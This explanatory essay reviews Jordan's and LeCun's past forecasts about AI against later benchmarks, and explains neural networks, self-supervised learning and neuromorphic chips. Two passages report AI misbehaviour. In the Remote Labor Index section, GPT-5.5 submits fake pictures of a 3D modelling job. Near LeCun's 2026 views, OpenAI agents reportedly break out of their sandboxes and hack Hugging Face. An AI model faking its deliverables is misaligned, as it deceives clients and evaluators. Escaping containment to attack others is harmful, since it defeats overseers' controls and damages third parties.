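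Jordan correctly predicted that systems would become less restricted, but not how it would happen. He thought progress in answering questions would depend on how much data each domain had and on paying people to write down what they knew about it. Instead, researchers trained very large neural networks to predict the next word in text on almost every subject, and one network learned to handle many domains. Jordan had expected to rely less on neural networks. In an online question session excerpted in Gradient Flow's *Bits from the Data Store*, he called them one important tool among many and said he rarely used them when advising companies.

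Jordan's forecast about the Turing test was more accurate. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges who chatted with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the program for the human 73 percent of the time. Gomes had said in 2014 that nobody would mistake Google's systems for a person. But the result was a passing news story and did not mark the arrival of a new kind of being, roughly as Jordan had predicted when he compared the test to Groundhog Day.

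The research group METR measures how capable these systems are by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group first times skilled people on each task. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate changes as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026 and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

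Jordan's demand for error bars applies to these figures too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because people differ so much in speed that a systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

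METR's tasks are mostly in software, so they provide little evidence on Gomes's question of whether a machine can work across many domains. The Remote Labor Index tests that more directly, with 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026. Anthropic reported that by November its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21 percent.

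A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI works in only one domain. But the best model still failed on more than half of the projects, and some of the failures recall Jordan's remarks on vision. 新智元 reports that in one 3D modeling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its work, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. AI judges were poor at this kind of checking and overrated GPT-5.5's work nearly threefold.

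AI is also weaker at tasks whose answers a computer can't check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw in its own work.

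Jordan does not think imitating a person should be the goal. In the 2018 essay he argued that it was more urgent to build large systems of people, computers and data that work safely, and that this needed a new branch of engineering. In a 2025 paper he criticized the use of human thought as the benchmark for AI, arguing that people are social and much of their intelligence lies in how they deal with each other. He wanted designers to draw on economics as well as computing and statistics.

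## The Yann LeCun interview and the comparison of computers with brains

The first part of Gomes's interview with Jordan was about brains, a subject Gomes returned to in two later pieces for IEEE Spectrum. He complained that engineers who spoke of the "neurons" and "synapses" on their chips were committing "an incredible abuse of language", because a real neuron is "a living, breathing cell of unbelievable complexity".

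### What an artificial neuron computes

Jordan largely agreed. In deep learning, he told Gomes, each neuron is "really a cartoon", a weighted sum that passes through a nonlinear function. As a formula:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. Without f, many layers could do no more than one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A common choice for f is the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

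Suppose a spam filter considers how many links an email contains and how many times the recipient has written to the sender before. For an email with two links and one earlier message, if the weights are 1 and −0.5 and b is −0.5, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and f(1) is about 0.73. A statistician would call that a 73 percent probability of spam, and an AI engineer would call it the output of a neuron. Jordan made the same comparison when he said that logistic regression, a statistical procedure from the 1950s that had nothing to do with neurons, was "exactly the same little piece of architecture".

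Training changes the weights. If the email was genuine, the output should have been 0, so the error is 0.73. If the program lowers each weight by a tenth of the error times its input, and b by a tenth of the error, the weights become about 0.85 and −0.57, and b becomes about −0.57. The output for the same email falls to 0.64.

In a network with many layers, an error in the output could come from any of the earlier weights. Back-propagation passes a signal backwards through the layers to work out how much each weight contributed. Jordan called back-propagation the most successful algorithm in deep learning and thought it "pretty clear" that the brain does nothing like it. Some neuroscientists have looked for ways the brain might approximate the algorithm, but nobody has shown that the brain does. Jordan added that deep-learning systems have no spikes, the electrical pulses that real neurons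 send, and no dendrites, the branches that receive them.

Gomes then asked Jordan whether he would ban using the brain's biology as a model in computing. Jordan said no, because researchers should take inspiration from anywhere. In the 1980s, thinking of the brain as highly parallel had helped them move beyond computers that did one thing at a time. He objected to researchers using the brain to make claims about what they had achieved.

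He also blamed the media for some of the misinformation about AI. Gomes objected, saying academics were often "desperate for people to write stories about them", and Jordan conceded that it was "a partnership".

### What LeCun said about deep learning

Unlike Jordan, LeCun had spent decades developing the convolutional networks behind much of deep learning's success. Gomes interviewed him in 2015 and asked for his least favorite description of deep learning. LeCun chose "It works just like the brain", according to excerpts in Carr's blog post *Brains, real and metaphorical*. He said the comparison gave deep learning an "aura of magic", which was dangerous because it led to hype. AI had gone through several winters, he said, "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver".

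Gomes noticed that LeCun spoke of "units" rather than "neurons". LeCun confirmed that neuroscience had inspired some parts of his models, while others came from theory, intuition or experiment. But *Deep Learning for AI*, his Turing Award lecture with Bengio and Hinton, places their work in a "brain-inspired paradigm". That is compatible with what he told Gomes, because a design can start from an idea about the brain without working the way the brain does.

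Gomes also asked what deep learning could do that other methods couldn't. LeCun answered that "shallow" systems, with one or two layers, were limited in the complexity of the functions they could compute. Engineers could design features by hand for a simple classifier to use, but this was slow and difficult. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* gives lines and corners as examples of such features. Engineers could also feed the pixels directly into a two-layer network, but it would fail unless it was impractically large.

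Depth can save work when a system must determine whether an odd number of 20 pixels, each on or off, are on. A system that lists every pattern with an odd number on needs 2^19, or 524,288, patterns. A layered system can combine the pixels in pairs, then combine the results, and finish in 19 small steps over five layers. This example exaggerates the advantage, because a better shallow network could count the pixels, but it shows why LeCun called large shallow networks impractical rather than impossible.

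LeCun had a simpler explanation for the public, which appears in *Artificial intelligence easily taken for granted misconceptions* (2015), a rough translation of the interview. He described a box with a camera, two lights and a set of knobs. Someone shows the box dogs and cars and turns the knobs slightly after each mistake, until the correct light comes on even for dogs and cars it hasn't seen before. A typical deep-learning system of the time had 500 million knobs and was trained on 10 million pictures. This explanation is longer than the comparison with the brain, but it is accurate.

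### Learning without labels

The knob example describes supervised learning, because someone has labelled each picture. LeCun told Gomes that all industrial uses of deep learning at the time were supervised, "but it won't be that way in the future". Babies learn that the world is three-dimensional, and that a hidden object still exists, without anyone naming things for them. He called this unsupervised learning. Because the brain was much better at it, he concluded that artificial systems were "missing some very basic principles of biological learning".

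His forecast came true through language models. A model can practise predicting the next word five times on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", and the text contains every answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty for giving the correct word a low probability. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.1, a standard penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. LeCun describes it in *Meta's AI luminary LeCun explores deep learning's energy frontier* as using supervised methods without labels from people. Developers still add human answers and ratings afterwards, but most of what a language model learns comes from unlabelled text.

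In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says he worked for at least ten years on predicting video and was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. A language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary because the list is finite. Even a black-and-white picture eight pixels wide and eight high has 2^64 possible versions, about 18 billion billion, and real video is far more complicated.

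He was therefore right that labels would become less important, but the method that succeeded trains models on trillions of words, which has little in common with how babies learn. Either the missing biological principles were unnecessary for much of what language models do, or, as LeCun believes, the models will eventually reach a limit without them.

### What LeCun said about the Singularity

Gomes said LeCun had already disagreed with many of the ideas of the Singularity movement, and asked him why it was popular in Silicon Valley. LeCun said he was "kind of puzzled by that phenomenon". He cited MIT physicist Neil Gershenfeld's observation that the first part of a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, "looks a lot like an exponential". LeCun said that what looks like exponential progress is therefore very likely to hit a physical, economic or social limit and flatten.

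An S-curve closely resembles an exponential at first. When a standard S-curve has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is at 1.01 percent. When the S-curve is at 10 percent, the exponential is at 11 percent, and the exponential reaches the ceiling when the S-curve is halfway up. Early data therefore can't show where the ceiling is. This is a fair criticism of anyone who extends a trend indefinitely, but LeCun can't use it to determine whether progress will flatten below human intelligence or far above it.

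He was harsher about Kurzweil, who he said sold a lot of books with his positive view of the future and had "not contributed anything to the science of AI, as far as I can tell". LeCun thought Kurzweil had sold some fairly innovative products, but that they contained "nothing conceptually new". When Gomes asked what Kurzweil would accomplish in his job at Google, LeCun replied, "Not much has come out so far." A reader of Carr's post objected that Kurzweil had pioneered character recognition with a machine that read print aloud to blind people. Either way, Kurzweil's research record doesn't determine whether his forecasts are right.

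Gomes observed that researchers were "extremely dismissive" of the Singularity in private but milder in public, and asked whether this was because powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. LeCun didn't answer directly. He said researchers had to be optimistic without overselling, and that hype from people who were "either dishonest or self-deluded" made this harder.

Gomes then suggested that LeCun did not expect people to be downloading their consciousness into computers in 30 years. "Not anytime soon," LeCun said. When Gomes added, "Or ever," LeCun replied, "No, you can't say never; technology is advancing very quickly, at an accelerating pace."

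This was consistent with what LeCun had said a year earlier, when Piatetsky (2014) asked him in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* whether AI would reach Kurzweil's Singularity. He answered that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time".

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Facebook's parent, Meta, after 12 years and founded AMI Labs, which has raised a reported $1 billion, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He still considers language models useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. He told an audience in Seoul that these models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

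AMI is building what LeCun calls world models. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action, so a machine could try out plans before acting. LeCun's method first turns a video into a simpler description that leaves out unpredictable details, then makes predictions within that description. He compares this to the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, which works without tracking individual molecules.

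To support his case against relying on text, he makes a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in November. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens. Each token is roughly a word and takes up about three bytes, so the total is 60 to 90 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry around two million bytes a second. This comes to 115 trillion bytes, so a small child has seen at least as much data as the largest models are trained on.

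The comparison counts bytes without measuring how much anyone can learn from them. Most of each second of video repeats the previous second, while text is a condensed record of what people thought worth writing down. Children born blind develop human intelligence without this visual data, although they explore the world through touch and sound. The calculation makes it plausible that text leaves out a lot, but it can't show that the missing information is essential for any particular ability.

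LeCun also makes an argument similar to Leonard's about the self-driving car. People can ask an endless variety of questions, but developers can train a model on only some of them, so a system that seemed brilliant can "suddenly" look "totally stupid" on the rest. He exempts the successors of "pure" language models from part of his criticism, because systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best carry out a kind of search. Many leading systems also learn from images, so even if he is right about text alone, that would not show a limit on what those systems can do.

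In October he said that AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026). In those two fields a computer can often check answers, so an AI system can practice without a person grading its work. If that is why they are exceptions, AI should also get beyond replaying knowledge in other fields once computers can reliably check answers there.

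LeCun is still not worried about the dangers of AI. In 2015 he told Gomes that some possibilities were so distant that people could write science fiction about them but didn't need to worry yet, and he now calls an AI takeover science fiction. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. Bad containment may explain how the agents got out, but they still needed considerable skill to break into another company.

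### The chips that imitated neurons

LeCun told Gomes in 2015 that copying the details of neurons without knowing which ones matter was "cargo cult" science, the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that looks like science but lacks its substance. The projects he criticized included TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip that IBM had introduced in 2014. He thought it could have been useful if its designers had followed biology less closely, and that a chip built for convolutional networks would have been useful immediately.

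Gomes examined such chips two years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, which ran in the June 2017 print issue as "The Neuromorphic Chip's Make-or-Break Moment". He reported from a workshop that March at IBM's research center in Almaden, California.

An ordinary processor works in step with a clock. A neuromorphic chip uses spiking neurons, which send electrical pulses only if they receive enough pulses within a certain time. For example, a neuron that needs three pulses in ten milliseconds does nothing if it gets two. Because most of the chip is idle at any moment, it can use much less power.

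Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project at the University of Manchester, acknowledged that there was "a lot of hype" and "no compelling demonstration" of the chips beating the alternative in a large-scale use. Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo did not want to waste the excitement on "toy problems". A typical demonstration was a robot that found its way down a mountain trail.

The field had begun without an agreed purpose beyond brain research, and Gomes called its chips "something of a solution looking for a problem". Researchers found they could run deep learning networks on their hardware, and much of the field began to define success as supplying low-power chips for that purpose.

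But deep learning mostly needs large amounts of simple arithmetic, which conventional chips do well. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, said TrueNorth's energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account. Dally had a commercial interest in saying so, but researchers with no such interest also found it hard to move networks onto TrueNorth.

In the article, optimists said commercial neuromorphic products for server farms could appear in as few as two years. Furber was 80 percent confident that low-power parts suitable for phones would be available in five. By 2019 neuromorphic chips had gained no significant use in server farms, and conventional processors still run the big AI data centers in 2026. Phones did begin to run deep learning without the cloud, but on conventional circuits. Apple put a processor for neural networks into the iPhone in September 2017,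 three months after Gomes's article appeared.

Companies are still developing neuromorphic chips. In 2024 Intel delivered a research system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons to Sandia National Laboratories, and in 2025 the Dutch company Innatera launched a small chip for always-on sensors. These sensors are a sensible market because most of the time they have nothing to detect. The chips therefore have some commercial use, but far less than the optimists at Almaden wanted. IBM's TrueNorth team abandoned spikes in its next chip, NorthPole, in 2023, much as LeCun had recommended.

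### Whether a capable machine has to resemble a brain

Near the end of the 2017 article, Gomes recalled that inventors made progress in aviation only after they stopped copying flapping wings and studied forces such as lift. LeCun had used a similar example in a Paris lecture, *L'apprentissage Profond* (LeCun, 2016), citing the French engineer Clément Ader, who modelled an aircraft on a bat in the 1890s. LeCun recommended drawing inspiration from the brain but warned against copying it as Ader had copied the bat.

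Airplanes fly without flapping their wings, so the example counts against both brain-inspired chips and any suggestion that machines must resemble brains to be intelligent. Gomes never states that machines unlike brains can't become highly capable, although his "Or ever" to LeCun hints at a permanent limit. Neither Jordan nor LeCun drew that conclusion. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match people in every domain.

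The difference between brains and neural networks undermines one argument for early success, that a machine built like a brain should soon think like one. It also weakens Kurzweil's plan to get the necessary software by reverse-engineering the brain, especially if Jordan was right that understanding its deep principles will take "decades or even hundreds of years". But networks of weighted sums, trained by back-propagation, went on to do freelance work and research across many fields without any such understanding of the brain. Gomes was right that calling their parts neurons was misleading, but one couldn't judge from the name what the networks could learn to do.
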